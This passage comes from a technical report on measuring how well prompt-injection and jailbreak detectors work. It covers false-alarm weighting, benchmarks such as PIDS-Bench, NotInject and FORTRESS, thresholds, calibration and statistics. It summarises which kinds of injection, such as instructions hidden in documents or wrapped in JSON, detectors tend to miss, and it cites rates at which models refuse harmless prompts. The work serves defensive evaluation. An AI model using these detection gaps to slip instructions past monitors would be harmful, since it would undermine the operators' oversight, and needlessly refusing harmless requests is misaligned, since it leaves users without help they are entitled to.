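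Language is hard to test in isolation because the subject matter often changes with it. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) separated the two by writing 670 harmful tasks in four versions each, combining English or Korean text with American or Korean places and institutions. Across the tested models, answers tended to be less harmful in Korean, although many earlier studies had found that translation weakens refusals. In some models, the Korean setting partly offset this reduction in harm. When the researchers removed the jailbreak wording and asked directly, the effect of the Korean language shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones.

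Lee and colleagues tested models, so the direction of these effects may not be the same for guardrails, but their design applies to both. A tester who translates an English attack set into Korean but keeps the American agencies is testing prompts that few Korean users would write.

### Weighting groups by their share of traffic

A tester can correct for a wrong mix of messages if the test set divides them into groups. The overall rate is the sum, over all groups, of each group's traffic share times its rate:

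Overall rate = Σ (*w*ᵍ × *r*ᵍ)

For the FPR, *w*ᵍ is the share of harmless traffic in group *g*, *r*ᵍ is the FPR measured in that group, and the shares add up to 1.

In an invented example, a guardrail has an FPR of 0.3% on ordinary chat and 30% on harmless questions about computer security. Two services use it:

| Share of security questions | Calculation | Overall FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 30% | about 0.9% |
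| 40% | 0.60 × 0.3% + 0.40 × 30% | about 12.2% |

The guardrail is the same in both rows. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds of message would give an FPR of about 15%, which is wrong for both services.

Security questions cause about two thirds of the false alarms even at the service that gets few of them. A random sample of 1,000 messages from that service would contain only about 20 security questions, too few to measure their FPR well. It is better to collect several hundred messages from each group and weight the results afterwards. If the 30% FPR on security questions came from 15 flags among 50 questions, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 44%. The overall FPR at the service with many security questions could then be between about 8% and 18%.

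The mix of ordinary and hard benign prompts can also change which guardrail looks better. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that one text guard's block rate was 87 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for ordinary benign ones, but only 22 points higher than for hard benign ones. For another guard, these gaps were 80 and 71 points. If the operator weighs a miss and a false alarm equally, the first guard scores better only when hard benign prompts make up less than about an eighth of benign traffic.

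The formula works only if the test messages in each group resemble the messages in that group in the service. "Security questions", for example, may mean scam warnings at a bank but exploit reports at a software company. The weights can also change. This is a modest problem for ordinary traffic, which an operator can sample again, but a serious one for attacks, because attackers can switch to whatever gets through. Reporting the detection rate for each type of attack is therefore usually more informative than reporting a weighted average.

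### PIDS-Bench and hard benign inputs

PIDS-Bench shows how far apart the rates for different groups can be. Shire and Kim built a main dataset of 35,000 prompts, split into parts for training, setting thresholds and testing. They added five stress sets, each aimed at one kind of failure. They froze all the sets and published a digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone can detect a later change. All the prompts are single messages in English.

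One stress set contains 1,472 hard benign inputs. Of these, 872 come from public collections, mainly LMSYS-Chat-1M. Shire and Kim selected them by topic, such as security, system prompts or instructions, not by whether a detector had flagged them. The other 600 are harmless prompts written for the benchmark to look like attacks. A second annotator, who saw neither the original labels nor the detectors' verdicts, relabelled 200 of the 1,472 inputs and agreed in 199 cases on whether the prompt was harmless.

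Shire and Kim tested seven detectors. They trained three themselves, one that uses word frequencies and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. ProtectAI's detector and DeBERTa-PI are ready-made injection detectors. Prompt Guard 2 and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which have broader safety training, serve as comparisons. The figures below use each detector's default cut-off, or 0.5 for the three that Shire and Kim trained. F1 ranges from 0 to 1.

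| Detector | F1 on the main test set | FPR, external hard benign | FPR, curated hard benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

DeBERTa has the best F1 and flags only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test set, but it flags nearly a third of the external hard benign prompts. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 have low false positive rates, but each detects fewer than half of the injections in the main test set. The detectors that Shire and Kim trained had an advantage on the main test set because their training data came from the same sources.

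Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for the three detectors they had trained, repeating the training five times. No threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 together with an FPR of no more than 10% on the external prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest FPR averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the word-frequency detector. ProtectAI's detector had an FPR below 10% at its default threshold, but its F1 was too low, and tuning the threshold for F1 raised that score only to 0.929.

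In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32% of the hard benign prompts at 0.9 or more and most of the rest at 0.1 or less. A threshold high enough to pass the high-scoring benign prompts would also let many attacks through.

Adding training examples helped only on some prompts. Shire and Kim retrained DeBERTa and DistilBERT with 419 extra harmless prompts that resembled the curated ones:

| Detector and prompts | FPR before | FPR after |
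|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, curated | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, external | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, curated | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, external | 46.1% | 39.0% |

DistilBERT's smaller improvement on external prompts could be due to chance, because it varied widely between the five training runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra examples instead of 419 made no consistent difference. A developer who checked only the curated prompts would conclude that the false alarms had almost disappeared. Extra examples drawn from the same sources as the external prompts might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't test this.

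DeBERTa's results on the external prompts also varied by source. It flagged 37.0% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant (conversations written by volunteers) and 4.7% of those from Dolly (instructions written by employees of the company Databricks). The combined rate is close to the LMSYS rate because that log supplied 76% of the prompts. If the three sources had supplied equal shares, the combined rate would be 20%. DeBERTa also flagged 59.1% of external prompts that contained instruction-like phrases, such as a request to act as somebody, compared with 24.7% of the others.

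The difference in false positive rate (FPR) between the stress set and the main test set may come partly from wording rather than from the security topic. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the harmless prompts taken from public collections for the main dataset, while the LMSYS prompts in the stress set are in users' own words. The 1.2% FPR was therefore measured mostly on paraphrased text, and a detector might flag more of what people actually type on any subject. Testing on an unfiltered sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M would show how much of the difference comes from the topic.

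Shire and Kim warn that their stress-set rates do not estimate the FPR in deployment. Calculating that FPR from them requires knowing how often security-related language occurs in the service, which is *w*ᵍ in the formula. They treat the external rate as the more cautious reference and the curated rate as a worst case. However, the curated rate is not the worst case for every detector, since three of the seven flagged a larger share of the external prompts.

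### Changes of domain and format

PIDS-Bench also tests what happens when the subject changes. For each of four domains, Shire and Kim used 250 harmless texts from specialist collections and 250 injections that GPT-4o-mini wrote in the vocabulary of the domain. They published results by domain for two detectors:

| Domain | DistilBERT: FPR | DistilBERT: detection rate | Word frequencies: FPR | Word frequencies: detection rate |
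|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Legal | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

DistilBERT would frustrate lawyers with false alarms and fail to protect programmers, which its average detection rate of 86% does not show. Its false positive rate on legal texts was 25.4%, but this is only a rough figure because the rate had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across training runs. The harmless legal texts come from the European Court of Human Rights, so they may be fairly representative of the text a service that summarises judgments would handle, but not of the questions tenants would ask a service about their leases.

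Format can matter as much as subject. Shire and Kim changed only the presentation of 333 hard benign prompts. DeBERTa had flagged 38% of the full hard benign set. It flagged 72% of these prompts when they were inside JSON, a format tools often return, 80% when other text surrounded them, and 92% after a prefix resembling a system prompt. They advise particular caution about the prefix result, because the prefix could make a harmless prompt look like a real attempt to give the model new instructions. An operator whose guardrail checks tool results should still test it on text in the format those tools return.

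Attacks most commonly change format by moving from a typed prompt to an instruction inside a document. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged about 1% of 399 harmless typed prompts, then kept it fixed for other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the attack. All three did badly on documents containing an instruction to translate, encode or otherwise change the model's output.

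These misses may not be due to the document format. Biswas varied the wording and the format separately and found that the detectors responded mainly to harmful wording, which an instruction to translate a reply doesn't contain. His attacks therefore differed from typed prompts in both content and format, so comparing the two can't show which difference caused the misses. The thresholds are also fragile, since 1% of 399 prompts is only about four.

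### Trigger words, matched pairs and production traffic

Testers build the harmless part of a test set in several ways, each of which tests something different. One is to write harmless sentences around words that often occur in attacks. Li and Liu (2024) did this in *InjecGuard* to build NotInject, a set of 339 prompts. They compared word frequencies in attacks and in ordinary prompts, and kept the words that ranked much higher in attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences with one of these words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked the results. In a typical prompt, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code.

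NotInject can show whether a detector relies on such words. Li and Liu found that ProtectAI's detector flagged 43% of NotInject's harmless prompts, compared with 14% of harmless prompts from other sources. NotInject can't show how many false alarms a service will have, because it doesn't measure how often users write such prompts. Li and Liu also caution that the set may not capture the variety within fields such as healthcare and finance, and so may understate the problem there.

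A low FPR on NotInject is a good sign only if the detector also finds injections. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged just one NotInject prompt, but it detected only 28% of the attacks. It is a content filter, so words like "ignore" are unlikely to trigger it. It flagged 4.8% of the other harmless prompts, which suggests that benign inputs that are hard for an injection detector may be easy for a content filter, and vice versa.

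*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite, another guard model, flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. These rates are much lower than those of the 2024 injection detectors, but Qwen3Guard is mainly a filter for harmful content, and its increase comes from only four prompts.

Trigger-word sets have a further weakness once developers train against them. Li and Liu reduced their detector's FPR on NotInject from 36% to 13% by adding 1,000 harmless training sentences. They didn't train on NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added sentences and those in NotInject, each containing one to three suspicious words or word fragments. Given what Shire and Kim found with curated prompts, part of this gain may not extend to sentences that people write.

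A matched pair consists of a harmful prompt and a harmless one on the same topic. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) provides 500 such pairs about weapons, political violence and crime. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for an updated version of a 1950 robbery in Boston, including how the robbers would disable modern security systems, while the harmless prompt asks for an account of the original robbery. Experts wrote both prompts and, for each pair, four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging whether a reply to the harmful prompt gives dangerous help.

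FORTRESS tests models, not guardrails. Its risk score is the average share of those questions that a panel of language models answers "yes", and its over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14.1 and refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a risk score of 66.3 and refused 1.4%. On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which also uses private prompts, Claude 4 Opus in its thinking mode has a risk score of 24.8 and refuses 1.9%, so a model can have low risk without refusing a fifth of harmless requests.

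The same pairs could test a guardrail if the tester replaced these scores with the guardrail's verdicts on both prompts in each pair. A guardrail that flagged 90% of the harmful prompts and 80% of their harmless partners would mostly be detecting the topic. Testers can't use the pairs to estimate the FPR on ordinary traffic, because few users ask about weapons or robberies. As with test sets that mix collected jailbreaks and ordinary chat, a detector could also tell the two prompts in many pairs apart by the disguise alone. Length might help too, since the harmless prompt in the robbery example is less than half as long as the harmful one.

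A tester who sends such pairs to a finished product must also find out whether the provider's filter or the model refused them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which uses 61 routine biology tasks and 46 risky ones, counts the two separately. Filter blocks outnumbered model refusals in most of the configurations tested. An over-refusal score that combines them doesn't measure the filter's FPR.

Only a sample of production traffic (messages from the live service) can estimate the FPR directly, because it contains each kind of message in its real proportion. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports testing Anthropic's earlier guardrail on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. The guardrail raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That figure applies to users of those two versions, and businesses that build their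 own products on the model may send quite different requests.

Researchers without access to production traffic can use a public log such as WildChat instead. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and compared how many attacks each one missed. The comparison is fair because every classifier refuses the same share of the same log. However, the classifiers might refuse a different share of another service's traffic, and some of the refused WildChat messages are probably harmful.

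The share of harmless prompts that PGuard, a guardrail for text and images, flags depends heavily on which prompts are tested. Its versions flagged between 6.1% and 15.4% on average on XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *PGuard* (2026) also reports that in ordinary traffic they flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of text prompts but at most 0.6% of prompts that combined text with other media. Even a sample of real traffic is therefore a poor guide if its messages differ in type from those the guardrail will handle.

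Production traffic may contain health details, passwords or account numbers, so an operator may not be able to show it to annotators or publish it. Replacing personal details with placeholders protects users but changes the text the guardrail receives. Asking users for consent avoids changing the text but can bias the sample, as it does in the public chat logs.

An operator can estimate the false positive rate while exposing few messages to annotators, because most traffic is harmless. If a guardrail flags 300 of 100,000 messages, annotators need to read only those 300. If 250 of them are mistakes, the false positive rate is about 0.25%. This doesn't work for the detection rate, because any missed attacks are among the 99,700 messages nobody has read.

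Results based on private messages are also difficult for outsiders to check. The licence of LMSYS-Chat-1M forbids redistributing its text, so Shire and Kim published a fingerprint in place of each prompt they took from it, together with a program that restores the text from a licensed copy. This works because other researchers can obtain LMSYS-Chat-1M. They usually can't obtain a company's production traffic, so they can't check an FPR measured on it.

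## Which measurements show how well a guardrail detects attacks?

The detection rate and the false-positive rate (FPR) together describe a guardrail's performance at one threshold. Developers often publish a single figure instead, such as precision, F1 or the area under a curve, because one number is easier to compare. All three can be very high even for a guardrail that would raise more false alarms than an operator could handle.

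### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Suppose a guardrail with a detection rate of 95% and an FPR of 1% checks one million messages, of which 0.1% are attacks. It catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks and also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. Precision is therefore 950 attacks out of 10,940 flags, or about 8.7%, so a reviewer finds one attack in about every twelve flags. On a test set that is half attacks, the same guardrail has a precision of about 99%.

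If *π* is the base rate and *D* the detection rate, the general formula is:

Precision = *π* × *D* / (*π* × *D* + (1 − *π*) × FPR)

When attacks are rare, precision depends mostly on the FPR. In the example, catching every attack would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to 48.7%. Precision also doesn't count missed attacks, so a guardrail that flags only one message a year has 100% precision if that message is an attack.

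The relevant base rate is the share of attacks among messages that reach the guardrail, which other filters can change. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied BARBICAN, their group's gateway for agents' tool calls, in which earlier stages send only doubtful inputs to a small classifier. In a test on 25,000 prompts, 7,453 reached the classifier. The surrounding rules allowed a "harmless" verdict to release only 152 of these, all of them attacks, so the classifier could never correct a false alarm, and replacing it with a much stronger one barely changed the system's results. Measuring the classifier's precision on its own would not have revealed this.

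### F1

F1 combines precision with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. Because it includes precision, it also depends on the base rate. The guardrail in the example has an F1 of 0.97 on the half-and-half test set and 0.16 on the million messages.

F1 doesn't count the harmless messages that a guardrail correctly passes, so a guardrail that flags everything can score well when most of the test set is attacks. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated their own injection detector, Gate, on 12,111 items from 16 public datasets. In one check, they put the F1 of a detector that flags every item at 84.4%, which implies that about 73% of the items were attacks. An F1 of 90% on such data would be only 5.6 points better than flagging everything.

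Choosing a threshold by F1 can also lead to too many false alarms. Goehausen and Sousa report Gate's results at two thresholds. The last column below applies the precision formula to traffic with 0.1% attacks:

| Threshold chosen for | F1 | Detection rate | FPR | Precision at 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 98.7% | 98.9% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| FPR of at most 1% | 97.4% | 95.4% | 1.0% | 8.7% |

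The threshold with the higher F1 catches 3.5 percentage points more of the attacks but raises about four times as many false alarms. Its F1 is still higher because the test set contains few harmless items to flag by mistake.

### The ROC curve and detection at a fixed FPR

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the FPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR at every threshold. The area under this curve, called AUC or AUROC, is 1 for a perfect guardrail and 0.5 for one whose scores are random. It doesn't depend on the base rate or the choice of threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing guardrails.

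However, the AUC averages the detection rate over every FPR from 0% to 100%, most of which would be too high in practice. FPRs below 1% span one hundredth of the curve's width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. A guardrail that caught no attacks at FPRs up to 1% and every attack above that would have an AUC of 0.99, but it would be useless to an operator who couldn't accept an FPR above 1%. Another guardrail might score half of all attacks above every harmless message and fail to distinguish the other half from harmless messages. Its AUC would be only 0.75, but it could catch 50% of attacks with no false alarms.

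The alternative is to fix an acceptable FPR first, find the threshold that produces it and report the detection rate there. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, argue for doing this at very low FPRs. Their reason is the base rate. A company that screens all the traffic to its model also screens ordinary chat, which contains almost no injections, so even a small FPR produces more false alarms than catches. They trained several language models as detectors on 20,000 items and tested them on about 24,000 items from other datasets:

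| Model trained as a detector | AUC | Detection at 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR | At 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.960 | 67.3% | 30.8% | 22.3% |

Except for the largest model, AUC is a poor guide to how many attacks a model catches at a low false positive rate (FPR). FLAN-T5-large has the second-best AUC but catches fewer attacks at 1% FPR than two models with lower AUCs. DeBERTa catches no attacks at 0.05% FPR because only a threshold at the maximum possible score gives so few false positives.

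The ranking also depends on which low FPR the tester picks. Of two existing detectors, Meta's first Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but InjecGuard caught more attacks at 1% FPR (20.4% against 12.8%). Prompt Guard caught more at 0.1% (9.4% against 6.6%), and InjecGuard was ahead again at 0.05%. Differences at such low rates may be partly due to chance, because an FPR of 0.05% would amount to six false alarms if half of the test items were harmless.

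How low the FPR must be depends on what happens after a flag. For the largest detector in the table, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision from about 9% to 40% in traffic with 0.1% attacks, but the detector would miss nearly another 30% of all attacks. The lower FPR is probably worth it if every flag blocks a user, but it may not be if a flag only sends the message to a more careful check, as in the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested. False alarms also add up over the turns of a long conversation, which is a reason to aim for a lower FPR.

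A detection rate at a fixed FPR still depends on the harmless messages and attacks used to measure it. Prompt Guard detected 12.8% of attacks in Jacob and colleagues' test, but they note that Meta reported 71% detection at 1% FPR for the same model.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on the outputs of agents' tools. One of them, PIGuard, caught about 74% of injections at its default threshold on outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated agent environment, but flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate (FPR), it caught 2.1%. Another detector, Sheltron, can also take the user's request as input, though its documentation doesn't mention this. Adding the request raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its detection at 1% FPR from 20.1% to 9.0%, a drop that a developer comparing only AUROC would have missed.

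Every measure described so far counts each attack equally, whether or not it would have worked. To see whether this matters, Biswas ran 210 injections on an undefended model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 41% of them succeeded. The success rate was 38% for injections that ProtectAI's detector had missed and 46% for those it had caught, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the detector was not clearly better at catching attacks that worked.

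### Setting the threshold before the test

A tester can choose a threshold without using the test results as follows:

1. Divide the labelled data into a validation set and a test set, both separate from any data used for training.
2. Decide the highest FPR that the service can tolerate.
3. Run the guardrail on the harmless validation items and place the threshold so that the tolerated share scores above it. With 2,000 items and a target of 1%, it goes between the 20th and 21st highest scores.
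4. Freeze the threshold.
5. Run the guardrail on the test set, and report both the detection rate and the FPR measured there.

The measured FPR will rarely be exactly 1%, because the threshold depends on a few high-scoring validation items. With 2,000 harmless items, the true FPR will usually be between about 0.65% and 1.5%. With about 400, the number in Biswas's test, it could be between 0.4% and 2.5%.

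If the tester sets the threshold on the test items themselves, the FPR on those items automatically meets the target, so the test cannot reveal a badly placed threshold. Liu did this and states that it favours the detectors. Jacob and colleagues also did it, and write that they should have used validation data. The effect is probably small when a tester sets a single threshold on thousands of items, but it can be large when the tester tunes a separate threshold for each small dataset.

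Gate's results on 125 items from BIPIA, a set of injections in documents, show how much the threshold can affect F1. At the threshold used for all datasets, Gate's F1 was 80.2%, below the 88.0% that another detector's developers had published for their own detector. Goehausen and Sousa then chose a new threshold on the same 125 items to match the other detector's FPR of zero, and Gate's F1 rose to 91.9%. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold and scoring on the same items slightly overstates the result. More seriously, their table includes matched results only where they improve on Gate's original score, and omits those where matching would have lowered it.

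The paper is also unclear about how its headline threshold, which has a 1% false positive rate, was chosen. One passage describes searching the held-out predictions used to compute the reported scores, while another describes choosing the threshold on separate validation data. The two methods should give similar results because there is only one threshold for 12,111 items.

Thresholds chosen to maximize F1 can vary widely with little change in F1. Goehausen and Sousa trained Gate five times on different parts of the data, and the best thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. This suggests that F1 on this data gives little guidance on where to set the threshold, although they describe the thresholds as tightly clustered. Shire and Kim found an even wider range for DeBERTa, from 0.01 to 0.904 over five training runs.

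### When the threshold meets other data

Even a carefully chosen threshold can fail on new data, because harmless messages of another kind may receive higher or lower scores. For the documents with instructions to change the model's output, Biswas compared the thresholds he had set on typed prompts with ones reset to give a 1% FPR on harmless documents:

| Detector | FPR on documents, original threshold | Attacks missed, original threshold | Attacks missed, reset threshold |
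|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |

At their original thresholds, ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed the same share of attacks, but ProtectAI's raised nearly three times as many false alarms. Comparing only misses would hide this difference. When the thresholds were reset to limit false alarms, the detectors caught almost no attacks, so no choice of threshold would have made them useful on this data. ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.42, which means it tended to score the harmless documents higher than those with injections.

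The prompted language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct missed 80.5% of the same attacks but flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so its threshold was stricter than intended. Biswas concludes from its AUROC of 0.909 that its scores separate attacks from harmless documents and that only the threshold was wrong. A lower threshold would surely catch more attacks, but a model with that AUROC can still detect poorly at a 1% FPR. Liu ran the same model with a different prompt on a broader selection of BIPIA attacks and set the threshold for a 1% FPR on that data. It caught only 14.9% of the attacks.

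### Treating scores as probabilities

Operators may read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of an attack. This is justified only if the guardrail is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the items with that score really are attacks. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts items into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of attacks there, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

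ECE = Σ (*n*ᵇ / *N*) × |average scoreᵇ − share of attacksᵇ|

Here *n*ᵇ is the number of items in bin *b* and *N* is the total. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

Gate's ECE was 0.008, and 0.002 after Goehausen and Sousa adjusted the scores to match the observed frequencies. These are very good figures, but they apply to data that was mostly attacks. If 73% of test items are attacks, a calibrated score of 0.9 is about 3.3 times as common among attacks as among harmless items. In traffic with 0.1% attacks, the same score would mean about a 0.3% probability of an attack, even if the attacks and harmless messages were otherwise like those in the test.

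When attacks are a small part of the data, a detector can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still miss many of them. In Biswas's test, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an ECE of 0.062 on 838 documents, 60 of which contained scams or misinformation. A detector that gave every document a score of zero would have had an ECE of 0.072 (60 / 838), which is only slightly worse. Among *N* messages, *m* attacks with scores near zero add at most *m* / *N* to the ECE, so missing all 1,000 attacks in a million messages would add at most 0.001.

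Biswas therefore also calculated the error on attacks alone, which was 0.907. This shows that attacks received low scores, but it isn't evidence of bad calibration in the usual sense, because it mixes poor calibration with poor detection. A detector that couldn't distinguish the documents and gave each one a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated, yet its error on attacks alone would be 0.93.

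Biswas's main measure, severity, is the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, where *p* is the detector's score. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and kind of attack for which he reports it. These values are high largely because the thresholds were low, from 0.004 to 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so severity could not have been less than 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this floor and adds that the missed attacks scored only about 0.001 to 0.007 on average. With scores this low, an operator who sent only messages with middling scores to a human reviewer would not catch these attacks.

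### How much a test set can establish

A guardrail that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless items may still have an FPR of nearly 1%. If the true FPR is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so 0.99% is the 95% upper bound. For *n* items with no false alarms, the bound is about 3 / *n*, so showing that an FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo, which puts the upper bound on its FPR at about 0.9%.

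The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the uncertainty of a measured rate. The tester draws items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set. After calculating the rate on thousands of such samples, the tester reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) uses this method for ten guard models on 1,445 prompts and describes it as robust even for accuracy near 0 or 1. But it fails when the measured rate is exactly 0 or 1. If a guardrail raised no false alarms on 300 items, every sample would also contain none, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%.

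All these calculations assume that the items are independent, which is often untrue of recorded attacks. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 attacks made from 50 templates, with 20 attacks each. A guardrail that recognises a template will probably catch most of its versions, so the results within a template are correlated. With *m* attacks per template and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the number of independent attacks that would carry the same information is:

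Effective number = total / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 attacks give about as much information as 95 independent ones. For a measured detection rate of 90%, the margin of error grows from about 2 percentage points to 6. Generating more versions of each template hardly reduces it. With 200 attacks per template instead of 20, the set would contain 10,000 attacks but give only about as much information as 100 independent ones.

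The bootstrap can account for this if the tester draws whole templates instead of single attacks. Each sample then consists of 50 templates, drawn with replacement, and all their attacks. Conversations should also be drawn whole, with their turns kept together. This method doesn't require an estimate of *ρ*, but it needs a reasonable number of groups. Liu's main AgentDojo set contains 432 injected outputs made with only three attack templates, which are too few to resample, so reporting the rate for each template would be more informative. Liu resampled whole tasks for the share of tasks that a detector interrupts but resampled single outputs for detection rates, so the intervals for detection rates are probably too narrow.

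Intervals also apply only to the kind of data in the test. Goehausen and Sousa drew 10,000 samples, keeping the numbers of attacks and harmless items from each dataset fixed. Their intervals estimate how much the results would vary with other items from the same 16 datasets, but not how Gate would perform on a different dataset.

### Comparing two guardrails on the same items

Two guardrails that run on the same items share the luck of an easy or difficult test set, so a comparison should use the items on which they disagree. McNemar's test does this. If *b* is the number of items that only guardrail A gets right and *c* the number that only guardrail B gets right, the test statistic is:

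χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose guardrail A catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and guardrail B catches 880. If A catches 30 attacks that B misses, and B catches 10 that A misses, χ² is 10, which is strong evidence that A is better. If those counts are 110 and 90, χ² is 2, and the difference could easily be chance. The detection rates are the same in both cases, so readers can't run the test from published rates alone.

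Two guardrails can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. In Young's results, Qwen3Guard was right on 85.3% of the prompts (interval 83.4% to 87.1%) and WildGuard on 82.8% (80.8% to 84.8%), but Young reports that McNemar's test gave *p* < 0.001. Ten models make 45 possible pairs, some of which would differ significantly by chance, so Young lowered the significance level from 0.05 to 0.05 / 45, or 0.0011. This correction doesn't account for prompts that share a template. McNemar's test assumes independent items, but 500 of the prompts came from a collection of real jailbreaks, where people often reuse the same wording. Resampling whole templates and recalculating the difference between the two guardrails in each sample would account for both the reused wording and the fact that the guardrails were tested on the same prompts.

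### Items with no verdict

Some guardrails don't return a verdict for every item. A guard model may refuse to answer, return text that the tester's program can't interpret, or answer the user's request instead of judging it. Young found that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, a guard model from IBM, answered the user's request in 11.1% of its responses.

That model flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The other 37.6% apparently received no readable verdict. Among the harmless prompts, it flagged 25.7% and allowed 65.7%, which leaves 8.6%. Its rates depend heavily on how a tester treats the missing verdicts:

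| Treatment of missing verdicts | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 49.9% | 25.7% |
| Drop the items | 80.0% | 28.1% |
| Count them as flags | 87.5% | 34.3% |

Dropping prompts that received no verdict makes a weak detector look adequate, because verdicts were missing four times as often for harmful prompts as for harmless ones. Scoring should instead match what the deployed system does when the guardrail gives no verdict. If the system lets the message through, a missing verdict on an attack is a miss, and if it blocks the message, a missing verdict on a harmless prompt is a false alarm. Young's accuracy figures count missing verdicts as errors for both kinds of prompt, which combines the lowest detection rate in the table with the highest FPR, a result that neither system would produce.

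## How should whole conversations and agent traces be scored?

A detection rate is a share of items, so the tester has to decide what counts as an item in a long interaction. A conversation of 20 messages can count as one item or 20, and an agent's trace can count as one item or as one item per tool call. This choice can determine whether the same guardrail looks good or poor.

### Turns, conversations and steps

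| Unit | What the guardrail reads | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | One message alone | Whether that message breaks the policy |
| Conversation so far | All messages up to the current one | Whether an attack is under way by then |
| Finished conversation | Every message | Whether the conversation contains an attack or a harmful reply |
| Agent step | A proposed tool call, usually with the steps before it | Whether the call is safe to run |
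| Full trace | The request and all tool calls and results | Whether the agent did anything unsafe |

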